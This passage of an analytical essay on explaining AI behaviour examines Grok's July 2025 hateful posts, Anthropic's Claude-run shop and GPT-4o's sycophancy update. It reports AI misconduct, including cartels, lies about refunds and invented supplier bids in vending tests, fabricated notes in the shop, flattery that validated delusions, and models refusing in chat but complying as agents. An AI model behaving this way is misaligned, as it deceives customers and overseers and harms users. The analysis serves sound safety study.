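xAI also wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". If this means that nobody altered the weights on the night of 7 July, it may well be true. xAI says that no other service using its Grok models was affected, and Mowshowitz noted at the time that, by all reports, the private version of Grok was behaving normally. If both products ran the same model, the difference between them lay in the text and software around it.

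But a model produced the posts from the instructions, and its weights determined how it responded to a request to match the tone of a hateful thread. Whether the model counts as a cause of the posts depends on which alternative case we compare with.

People make the same choice when they explain fires. A warehouse fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but investigators name the spark because the oxygen was also there the day before and in every warehouse that didn't burn. The oxygen is a *background condition*, something the fire needed but which did not differ between the cases being compared. In a chamber that engineers keep filled with nitrogen, sparks may be routine. If air leaks in and a fire starts, investigators will blame the air, even though the chemistry is the same, because the air is what differs from the times when sparks caused no fire.

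For Grok, the comparisons can be made in two directions. This table gives illustrative figures for how often replies to hostile threads contain hate speech.

| | Ordinary instructions | With the eleven lines |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's model | 1% | 20% |
| another company's model | 1% | 2% |

To explain why Grok behaved worse on Tuesday than on Monday, we compare the two cells in the top row. The model is the same in both, so the instructions are the cause and the model is a background condition. To explain why this happened to Grok and not to another chatbot with the same instructions, we compare the cells in the right-hand column, where the roles are reversed and the model is the cause. If the bottom right figure were also 20%, the choice of model would make no difference, and the posts would be independent of the model in a much stronger sense than xAI has shown.

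Nobody appears to have published a test that fills in the whole table. Because xAI released the eleven lines, anyone can try them on another company's model. The top row is harder to fill in, because outsiders don't have the rest of the text from that day and can't be sure which model was running. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* repeats a suggestion that the bot on X was already using Grok 4, which xAI had not yet announced.

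The New York Times repeatedly asked Grok questions from an ideology survey. According to FlowingData (2025), xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left by 11 July. The Decoder attributes most of these changes to simple prompt edits. If so, xAI can change Grok's answers by editing its instructions but has only loose control over the direction of the change.

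Other tests compared models. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, rated six of them on how well they identified and countered antisemitic and extremist content, and Tom's Guide reports that Grok came last. A CNN correspondent tried to get antisemitic remarks out of paid versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. With some effort, she got Grok to adopt a white nationalist tone, according to Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt ‘White Nationalist Tone’ During Experiment*. The old instructions probably played no part in her result, since xAI says that they affected only the bot on X. Neither test used the eleven lines, so the results make it more likely that the model mattered on 8 July, but they don't show how much.

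Mowshowitz was very confident that the published line about political incorrectness would not have made ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini behave anything like this. He did not test this, and he wrote before xAI named the other lines. He and Read both suspected that xAI had also changed the model's training. xAI's later account does not mention such a change or rule it out.

xAI and its owner did not keep to one explanation either. The company's first statement, quoted by DW, spoke of updating the model "where training could be improved". On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, with xAI's account already public, he complained that he had spent hours trying to steer Grok between two political extremes with the system prompt, but that "too much garbage" was coming in "at the foundation model level" (Maginative (2025) reproduces the post). He was describing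 a general difficulty and not the 16 hours in particular. All these explanations could be true at once, since a compliant model trained on unpleasant text is just the kind that a line about matching tone could set off.

Users are prone to the opposite of xAI's error. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what users think of system prompts, warns that people may mistake behaviour that comes from instructions they can't see for a trait of the model. A two-by-two comparison guards against both errors.

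The model and the wording do little to explain why unsuitable text reached the public. Read lists two earlier incidents in 2025. In February, somebody added an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI blamed an employee. In May, Grok kept bringing up South African racial politics, apparently after a change to its prompt at 3 a.m. xAI says it normally tests the whole bot, including its prompt, before a release. It doesn't explain how the July update got past those tests, although it says it has since added more checks.

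### When Grok 4 looked itself up

Musk unveiled Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the shutdown. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that it consistently answered "Hitler" when users asked only for its surname. xAI said that Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler", the name Grok had given itself days earlier (quoted in Willison, 2025).

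Grok 4 also searched when people asked for its opinion. When asked to say in one word whom it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that the system prompt contained no instruction to do this. It did include an instruction to find sources representing all parties and stakeholders.

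Outsiders could check this episode much better than the first, because Grok 4 displayed its searches and anyone with access could repeat the question. Several people did, including Willison. They could also vary it. When the question began "Who should one support" instead of "Who do you support", Grok 4 gave a longer answer that drew on a range of sources. That supports xAI's explanation that the model, when asked what it thinks, reasons that an AI has no opinions and looks for its maker's. The explanation may not cover every case. The news agency AFP confirmed the habit with "Should we colonize Mars?", a question that doesn't ask for Grok's own view, in *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025). (Musk owns a rocket company, so he is an obvious person to look up on Mars.)

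xAI responded by adding to the prompts again. One new line told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later extended that line with the words "even when asked", perhaps because some users had got round it. A comment in the prompt, which The Decoder reproduces, added that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". So within days of calling one failure independent of the model, xAI was planning to change the model to correct another.

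### Outputs that come back as inputs

No snapshot of Grok 4 contains the history behind its surname answer. On 8 July, an earlier Grok, or possibly an early release of the same one, used the name on X. People copied the posts, joked about them and reported them. Grok 4's search then found this material, the software placed it in the model's input, and the model answered with the name. Users posted the new answers, which gave later searches more to find.

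This is a *feedback loop*, in which a system's output changes its surroundings and the changed surroundings become part of its later input. In symbols, if xₜ is the input at time t, yₜ the output and eₜ the state of the web and of X, then

yₜ = f(xₜ, eₜ)

eₜ₊₁ = g(eₜ, yₜ)

We can learn from an account of f alone, however detailed, that the model repeats what it finds about itself, but not why the meme was on the web to be found. The model would not have found the meme if it had searched the web as it stood on 1 July, even with the same weights, instructions and question. Engineers could test this by giving the model search results saved before 8 July and seeing whether the answer changes.

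A loop can also make a small change in a system look much bigger. Suppose each hateful reply leads on average to R others, because people quote it and because it attracts users who want to provoke more. If R is less than 1, one reply eventually produces a total of

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

including itself. If an instruction doubles R from 0.45 to 0.9, the total goes from about 1.8 to 10. Above 1, the numbers keep growing until something else stops them, such as the company switching the bot off. xAI says it disabled Grok because of "increased abusive usage", which fits this picture, but it has published nothing from which anyone could estimate R.

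The loop inside a single thread complicates ablation. xAI checked its repair by simulating the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies. Suppose one of these threads includes a hateful reply that Grok wrote under the old instructions. If engineers delete the line about tone and generate only the next reply, the model can still imitate the earlier one. They will measure the line's direct effect on the last reply but miss its indirect effect through the thread, so they may conclude that the line mattered less than it did. To measure both, they would have to rerun the conversation from its first post, with a person or another program playing the users, who would have written different things if Grok had answered differently.

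## Claude's shop and the behaviour of an agent in its surroundings

Grok's posts on X were single replies, but an *agent*, a model whose scaffold lets it act repeatedly towards a goal, may work for weeks. What it does on one day depends on what it bought, promised and wrote down earlier. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Most of the evidence about the shop comes from these two companies.

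### A refrigerator with a manager

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month under the name Claudius. The system prompt told it to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The scaffold gave it:

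- a web search tool for finding products and suppliers;
- an email tool for contacting wholesalers and for asking Andon Labs' staff to restock the shop, at an hourly rate (the emails went only to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling Claudius);
- notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once;
- the office's Slack channels, where customers, who were Anthropic employees, could ask for things;
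- control over the prices at the checkout.

Claudius was good at finding unusual goods, such as a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, but bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted cubes too, and Claudius bought many, which it sold for less than it had paid. That purchase caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Anthropic published a chart of the losses but did not give a total.

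### Why the discounts lost money

Customers talked Claudius into giving them discount codes, and other customers used the codes to bargain down prices it had already quoted. It gave some things away, including a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

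Anthropic suggests that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. It also blames the scaffold, which lacked a proper system for tracking customers and left Claudius with serious memory problems. A third explanation is that customers tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could talk to it.

These explanations are not all answers to the same question. Helpfulness and persistent customers may explain why Claudius gave a discount rather than refusing one. They don't explain why the discount produced a loss rather than a smaller profit. If an item costs c, the shop adds a markup m, and the customer gets a discount d, the final price is

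(1 − d)(1 + m)c

which is below cost whenever m is less than d / (1 − d). With 25% off, the shop loses money on anything it has marked up by less than a third. Suppose a cube costs $60. Priced at $75, it sells for $56.25 after the discount, at a loss of $3.75. Priced at $120, it sells for $90 and makes $30. Claudius could be equally lenient in both cases, so what makes the difference is the starting price. Claudius often quoted prices for cubes without doing any research, so some sales would have lost money even if nobody had haggled.

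Missing records therefore explain the losses better than they explain the leniency. Showing Claudius what each item cost would test this. If it still sells below cost, not knowing the cost can't be the reason.

### Everything changed at once

Anthropic added purchase costs to the inventory system, but it also changed much else. Its second report, *Project Vend: Phase two*, came out in December 2025.

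| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4.0, later Sonnet 4.5 |
| Records | notes | a customer database, purchase costs always in view, reminders |
| Research | web search | a web browser and deeper searches for suppliers |
| Payment | no means of charging before ordering reported | links for collecting payment before ordering |
| Procedure | none reported | check prices and delivery times before quoting them |
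| Agents | Claudius | Claudius, a chief executive and a maker of merchandise |
| Places | San Francisco | San Francisco (two machines), New York, London |

The business improved, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic again gives no total for profit. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports sales of over $14,000 across the company's seven vending machines, but that is revenue rather than profit, and the machines used six different language models.

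The chief executive was a second agent, which Anthropic named Seymour Cash and introduced partly to stop the discounts. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Some of the leniency had moved into refunds and credits, so counting only discounts would exaggerate how much it fell. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money despite Cash's management.

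Anthropic ranks the new procedure among the changes that mattered most. The people who made that judgement watched the shop closely and may well be right, but they don't report running the shop without the procedure while keeping everything else the same. They also kept adjusting the set-up throughout, so the phases weren't clearly separated. Anthropic's staff, who were the customers, had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, which would have reduced the discounts even if Claudius hadn't changed.

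A proper comparison would vary the model, the records and the customers separately. An old and a new setting for each would give eight versions of the shop. A program would have to play the customers, with a fixed level of persistence, because real customers get bored. Experimenters would need to run each version several times and count each run as one observation, however many sales it contained, because a bad purchase in the first week affects the rest of the run. They would record sales below cost separately from everything Claudius gave away, including refunds and credits.

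Even this would not isolate the effect of helpfulness, because Sonnet 4.5 differs from Sonnet 3.7 in many other ways. If the new model gave away less, the reason might be that it is better at arithmetic or at remembering its own decisions. To test the helpfulness explanation, Anthropic would have to compare two versions of one model that differed only in their training to be helpful.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test that Andon Labs built, in which each model runs the same simulated vending business for a year, five times. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, while Gemini 3 Pro ended with just under $5,500. The choice of model clearly affects profit in this simulation.

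Some later Claude models pursued profit aggressively. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview set up price cartels and lied about paying refunds, while Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set a record for the test while inventing supplier bids and ignoring refunds. These models are assistants too, so being trained to be helpful can't by itself explain why Claudius was so easy to take advantage of. But they dealt with simulated customers and competitors, while Claudius dealt with colleagues who were having fun, so the comparison changes both the model and its surroundings. TechRepublic also warns that the simulation does not prove how Opus 5 would behave in a live business.

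### An ant on a beach

In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon describes an ant making its way home across a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe because the ant turns aside for pebbles and climbs around small dunes. Simon argues that the ant itself may be quite simple, and that the complexity of its path mostly reflects the complexity of the beach. He suggests that the same is true of people.

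Much of what Claudius did fits this description. Its instructions didn't mention tungsten, and it sold tungsten cubes because an employee asked for one. An explanation of the shop's strange range of goods has to include the customers' requests, but could include very little about the model's weights.

Anthropic tested roughly the same agent in different surroundings by letting *Wall Street Journal* reporters try the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. The reporters talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and its entire stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). This is good evidence that Anthropic's later success depended partly on who the customers were, although the comparison wasn't controlled, because the newsroom's shop also had different stock and a different history.

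In 2026, Andon Labs moved on to a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees to manage. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). It chose the stock and decor but forgot to schedule anyone for opening day, and people at Andon Labs had to help with the lease and permits. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which relays a visit by SFGate, reports that by September the shop had few customers and was losing money. Luna's choice of stock may be to blame, but a competent human manager might also have lost money there, since the rent alone is $90,000 a year. The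 founders had chosen the premises and had told reporters that they didn't expect the business to be lucrative.

The comparison with the ant fails in several places, one being that Claude is not a simple agent. On 31 March 2025, Claudius claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the Simpsons. The model could have learned that address from its training text rather than from the shop or its customers. Simon partly answered this sort of objection by proposing to treat a person's stored memories as part of the environment to which a simple thinker adapts. Claudius's notes fit that idea well, since they sat outside the model and an engineer could edit them. But what Claude learned in training is spread through the same weights that do its reasoning, so nobody can separate it out and treat it as part of the environment.

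Unlike an ant, which touches the pebbles, an agent receives only what its scaffold passes on. At a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quoting Andon Labs). The missing stove explains why the eggs were useless, but to explain why Mona ordered them, we need to know whether anything in its input mentioned the kitchen's equipment. If nothing did, the fault was in the scaffold or its instructions. Otherwise, the model failed to use the information it had.

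Finally, Claudius's surroundings changed with its behaviour, whereas the ant leaves the beach much the same. Each discount may have taught customers that asking works. The same kind of feedback loop gave Grok 4 its surname. Over a month, Claudius and its customers did not form a nearly decomposable system, so a study of either alone would miss the haggling that developed between them.

### What a model's answers predict

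If an agent's behaviour depends so much on its surroundings, a model's answer about what it would do may be a poor guide to what an agent built on it will do. Many safety tests describe a situation in a few lines, offer some possible actions and treat the model's choice as a sign of how it would behave. One question in a widely cited test makes the model a babysitter who can either expose a child to something lethal or keep the child safe.

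Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, name the assumption behind this practice *scaffold-generalization*. It holds that a model's responses to such descriptions generalise to its behaviour in real situations once it has a scaffold. They doubt it because the two cases differ in four ways:

| Dimension | Questionnaire | Agent | In Claude's shop |
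|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | a short text that states the important facts | long, messy streams from which the agent must infer them | requests, jokes and complaints on Slack |
| Outputs | usually a choice from a short list | sequences of actions through tools | quotes, orders and price changes |
| Continual interaction | one reply | many steps, each affected by the results of the last | customers who came back with discount codes |
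| Internal processing | no memory of earlier sessions | plans, reasoning and stored memory | notes on balances and expected cash flow |

For inputs, they cite many studies in which models changed their answers when experimenters reworded a question without changing its meaning. So if a model makes contradictory predictions about its own behaviour in what is really the same situation, at least one of them is false.

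Much of their other evidence concerns ability. In one experiment they cite, a model with tools correctly answered 27.3% of a set of questions about dates, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without tools and 0.8% for a larger one. In another, a scaffold that organised a model's reasoning raised its success at a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. These results show that a scaffold changes what a system can do, but they are weaker evidence of whether an agent will do something that the model, when asked, says it would not do.

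The most relevant findings directly compare how models behave in chat and as agents. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model with bad tendencies standard training on human feedback, after which it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and consider it an open empirical question whether scaffold-generalization holds. That seems right, because the findings show that chat behaviour sometimes fails to predict agentic behaviour, but not how often or for which kinds of behaviour.

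Project Vend could have included a small test in which someone described the shop to Sonnet 3.7 in a paragraph, asked whether it would sell a $60 cube for $56.25 to a customer who kept asking, and compared the answers with what Claudius did. Neither of Anthropic's reports mentions such a test. Claudius did not keep its promise to abolish discount codes, but it made and broke that promise in the same scaffold, so we can't tell from this whether the scaffold caused the gap between its words and its actions.

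Testing the agent instead of the model solves only part of the problem. Other companies can put the same model into scaffolds its developer has never seen, and a result for one scaffold may not hold for another.

### Several agents and the traces they leave

When a system has several agents, each agent's surroundings include the others. Fortune (2026) reports that each of Andon Labs' shops and cafés uses a lead agent, with other agents under it for purchasing, logistics and messages to customers.

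A second agent can check the first, but only if it makes different mistakes. The chance that a bad deal gets past two checkers, A and B, is

P(both miss it) = P(A misses it) × P(B misses it | A misses it)

Suppose two agents, A and B, check the same deals, and each misses 30% of the bad ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, 9% of bad deals get past both. If B misses nine in ten of the bad deals that A missed, 27% get past both, so adding B lowers the share missed only from 30% to 27%. Claudius and Seymour Cash ran on the same model, and Anthropic attributes their shared blind spots to this. When an engineer proposed agreeing a price now for onions to be delivered in January, both agents were enthusiastic, and a member of staff had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Anthropic considers the merchandise agent, Clothius, a greater success, partly because it had a clearly separate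 job.

Two agents together can also behave in ways that neither does alone. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and Cash had been writing to each other all night about "eternal transcendence". Each agent's message became the other's next input, and there was no customer or colleague to change the subject. An explanation that cited only one agent's instructions would leave out the other agent's replies, which kept the conversation going. More forceful prompting eventually stopped these exchanges.

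Real ants, unlike the one in Simon's example, leave scent trails that other ants follow. Biologists call coordination through such traces *stigmergy*. In *Conversable Complexity*, Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) propose studying groups of AI agents through the traces they leave in shared surroundings, such as files, messages and tool calls. They call this "stigmergic interpretability" and list it as one of six sources of evidence, alongside a model's outward behaviour, the parts of an input responsible for an output, features, circuits, and the agent's answers to questions.

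One of their examples is *Agents of Chaos* by Shapira and colleagues, who set up six agents that could send messages, run commands and edit their own memory files. The scaffold kept feeding these files back to the models, so the agents' behaviour could change while the weights stayed the same. Unsafe instructions and confusion about identity spread from one agent to another. Examining each model separately would not show how a bad instruction travelled, but the messages and files might.

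Traces also allow experiments. Najarro and colleagues point out that researchers can read and edit an agent's files, so they can remove an entry and replay what followed.

Traces can be false. Cash once reported sales of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, with $12,287.25 still to go, although the difference is $12,350.80. In a more serious case, on 1 April 2025, Claudius promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it was a language model, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then recorded a meeting, which never took place, at which security told it that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Someone who had only the notes would have a documented but wrong explanation. The entry is still useful as a different kind of evidence, because Claudius told employees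 the same story and then went back to normal. Anthropic says it doesn't know what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered. Najarro and colleagues advise researchers to treat what agents write as evidence to check against other sources.

### Records for an investigation

Investigators of harm caused by an agent need to know in advance which records to request. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework based on methods that safety engineers use in other industries. It sorts possible causes into three types. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data. Contextual factors arise in the agent's surroundings, such as a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive factors are errors in how the agent handled the task, such as misunderstanding a request. The paper also lists records that help distinguish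 these causes: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools. Public incident reports usually lack this material, since an agent's written reasoning or browsing history may be private.

Here is how the shop's discounts might look under the framework:

| Type of factor | Possible cause of the loss | Record that would help |
|---|---|---|
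| system | training that rewards agreeing; no display of purchase costs | training documentation; the inventory tool as it was that week |
| contextual | customers who kept asking and shared codes | Slack messages in order |
| cognitive | failing to see that 25% off for nearly everyone is a general price cut | Claudius's reasoning and notes before each discount |

The types are a checklist, not rival explanations. A cognitive error usually has its own causes, so an investigator who stops at "the agent misjudged the price" has mostly restated what happened. A log is most useful when someone can use it to recreate the situation and change one thing.

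*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Luna decided to fire one of Andon Market's employees. Andon Labs, which formally employs the shop's workers, had promised in April that nobody's livelihood would depend on "an AI's judgment alone". Finding out why this employee lost the job would require Luna's instructions, its record of the employee's work, and any messages in which a person at Andon Labs approved the decision or could have stopped it.

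## ChatGPT's flattery and the history of a model's training

An agent's history includes more than its recent notes and orders, because training shaped its model long before anyone gave it a shop to run. In April 2025, a change in training altered how ChatGPT talked to its roughly 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind the chatbot, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault that researchers call *sycophancy*. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

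### Two accounts of one update

OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), gives more detail. It also describes a more serious fault than flattery, since the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

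According to the second post, the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that memory, which lets ChatGPT use stored information about a user, made the flattery worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence that it does so generally.

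OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It doesn't report retraining the model with one of the changes left out, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

The update's scores on OpenAI's evaluation datasets generally looked good, as did the results of A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users in the trial had liked it.

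OpenAI writes that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports instead that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found the update too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management went ahead because people who tried it came back to ChatGPT more often. Whether OpenAI missed the danger or overruled a warning about it matters a great deal for explaining why it released the model, though not for explaining why the model flattered people.

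The April update cannot explain everything users noticed that spring. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders were getting puzzling emails in March from people who felt ChatGPT understood them in a way nobody ever had. The Decoder also reports that the version OpenAI restored had problems with sycophancy too.

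### Adding up rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI combines scores from many sources, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. With two sources, the total reward might be

R = (1 − s)P + sU

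where P is the primary reward, U is the reward from user feedback, and s is the share that user feedback gets.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. One answer points out the flaws and the other calls the plan brilliant. (All the numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its own.)

| Answer | P | U | Total when s = 0.2 | Total when s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
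| frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The preferred answer switches when s passes 0.375, although the answers and their four scores stay the same. A thumbs-up is a proxy for a good answer, much as cost was a proxy for medical need. The higher s is, the more the model learns to pursue the proxy.

Training can turn a small lead into a large difference in behaviour. A common form of reinforcement learning also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The ideal result then gives each answer y a probability proportional to

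π₀(y) exp(R(y) / β)

where π₀(y) is the probability before training and β is the strength of the penalty. If the two answers were equally likely at first and β is 0.05, the frank one ends up with a probability of 94% when s is 0.2 and 12% when s is 0.5.

The same arithmetic shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can do damage together. The frank answer leads by 0.3 on the primary reward. If OpenAI adds a signal that favours the flattering answer by 0.2, the frank one still leads by 0.1. A second signal of the same size puts the flattering answer ahead. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before it combines them, and it says each of the April changes had looked beneficial individually. As with Grok's eleven instructions, it may be impossible to determine what share of the harm each change caused.

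### A new prompt, then the old model

OpenAI reduced the flattery first by editing the instructions and then by replacing the weights. The success of these changes doesn't show that the cause lay in both places, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause, as when paracetamol lowers a fever caused by an infection.

The two repairs show that the behaviour depended on both the instructions and the weights. But if OpenAI's account is right, it was the model that changed from one week to the next, so an explanation of the change in behaviour should cite the model. The instructions explain other differences, such as why the same model flattered people less on Monday morning than on Sunday afternoon.

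Restoring the old version is the stronger evidence about the cause. It supports the claim that the update increased sycophancy, but it reversed every part of the update at once, so it does not show whether the thumbs data was responsible. OpenAI gives no figures for how much either repair reduced sycophancy. It also does not say whether it withdrew the emergency instructions after restoring the old model. If it kept them, they may account for some of the later improvement.

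### Four questions from the study of animals

In 1963, the biologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four kinds of question about an animal's behaviour. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) gives his original names for them, which were causation, ontogeny, evolution and survival value. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) adapted them to machines, using birdsong as its example from biology. A bird's song can be explained by how the bird learned it or by how the species evolved, and a complete understanding requires both.

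| Question | What an answer describes | What OpenAI said about GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| mechanism | what triggers and produces the behaviour now | nothing about the network's internal activity; memory may worsen the flattery in some cases |
| development | how this system acquired the behaviour | several changes in training, which together weakened the primary reward |
| function | which consequences keep the behaviour in use | users in the trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it |
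| evolution | the incentives and inherited designs behind it | very little, apart from a series of earlier personality updates |

Zednik's four questions, from the first section, mostly concern a trained system in its current state. Development and evolution concern how it reached that state. Development covers one system's training and later upgrades, while evolution covers what developers carry over from earlier systems and why those systems succeeded.

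OpenAI answered the development question best, but its answer about function has an important gap. Rahwan and colleagues use "function" to mean whatever makes a behaviour persist, such as a benefit to users or companies, and they warn that websites that don't maximise engagement may lose out to those that do. If The Decoder is right that the new version won its trial because people returned more often, flattery may have helped get that version released. But the update also changed other things, including memory, and people may have come back for those. To find out, OpenAI would have had to compare two versions that differed only in how much they flattered.

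The public reaction then reversed the selection within days. Nobody could have predicted this from a trial that measured only whether people came back, and not what they would think of the model once they saw what it was doing.

### A direction for flattery

Outsiders can't look for the mechanism in GPT-4o, because OpenAI has not released its weights. Researchers have looked for flattery in other models instead. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced Anthropic's *persona vectors*, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. Their procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, applied a version of it to two open models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B. It works like this:

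1. The researchers write instructions that call for the trait and others that call for its opposite. For each trait, they combine 20 prompts with five wordings of the instruction, which gives 100 answers.
2. A second model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard the answers that fail.
3. They average the model's activity at one layer over the words of the remaining answers, separately for the trait and its opposite, and subtract:

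v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

To test whether this direction affects behaviour, the researchers *steer* the model, which means adding the direction to its activity while it writes:

h ← h + cμ(v / ‖v‖)

Here h is the activity at the chosen layer, μ is its usual size there, and c sets the strength of the steering. The test collected ten answers to each of 20 neutral prompts that had played no part in the extraction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues give the clearest figures for the malicious persona, where the average score was 1.6 out of 100 without steering and rose by 12.8 points with it. The effect is real but modest, and it relies on another model's scoring, which agreed well with human judgements.

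The researchers also repeated the procedure on saved copies of OLMo-3 from different stages of training to see when the directions appeared. The first usable ones appeared within the first 0.22% of *pretraining*, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Directions taken from pretraining, including the one for flattery, could still steer the finished chat model. Steering towards flattery weakened only when the developers trained OLMo-3 on preferences between pairs of answers. Preference training therefore worked against flattery in that model, whereas OpenAI suspects that user feedback encouraged it in ChatGPT. The effect presumably depends on which answers the preferences favour.

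If GPT-4o resembles OLMo-3, the April update strengthened a disposition the model had had since pretraining. This would not be surprising, because ordinary text is full of people agreeing with and praising each other. Explaining why GPT-4o could flatter at all would then require going back to its pretraining data, but the update alone would explain why it flattered more in late April.

Persona vectors can also help to predict what training will do. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a measure called the *projection difference*, which one can write as

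d = (h_data − h_model) · v / ‖v‖

where h_data is the activity produced by an answer in the training data, and h_model is the activity for the answer the model would have given by itself. If the first lies at 3.6 along the flattery direction and the second at 1.4, d is 2.2, and training on many such examples will probably make the model more flattering. The textbook reports that this catches examples that ordinary content filters miss. It would be harder to apply to the April update, because a reward supplies no finished answers to check. Engineers would first have to collect the answers that the new reward scored highly.

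Developers can also add the vector while they fine-tune a model. Because the vector already pushes the model towards flattery, fitting the data requires less change to the weights in that direction. When the developers stop adding the vector, the model should have changed less than it would have otherwise. This method uses a mechanism in the present model to control its development, which neither of OpenAI's repairs did.

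A direction that can change a behaviour isn't necessarily the one that normally produces it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two models, Gemma and Qwen, with vectors for general critical roles such as a sceptic or a judge. The best of these achieved 68% of the reduction in sycophancy produced by a vector made specifically for that purpose on Gemma, and 98% on Qwen, although they pointed in quite different directions from it. The paper cautions that different directions need not mean different mechanisms. Still, an engineer who stops the flattery by steering along one direction has a remedy but may not know what caused it, much like OpenAI after it edited the system prompt.

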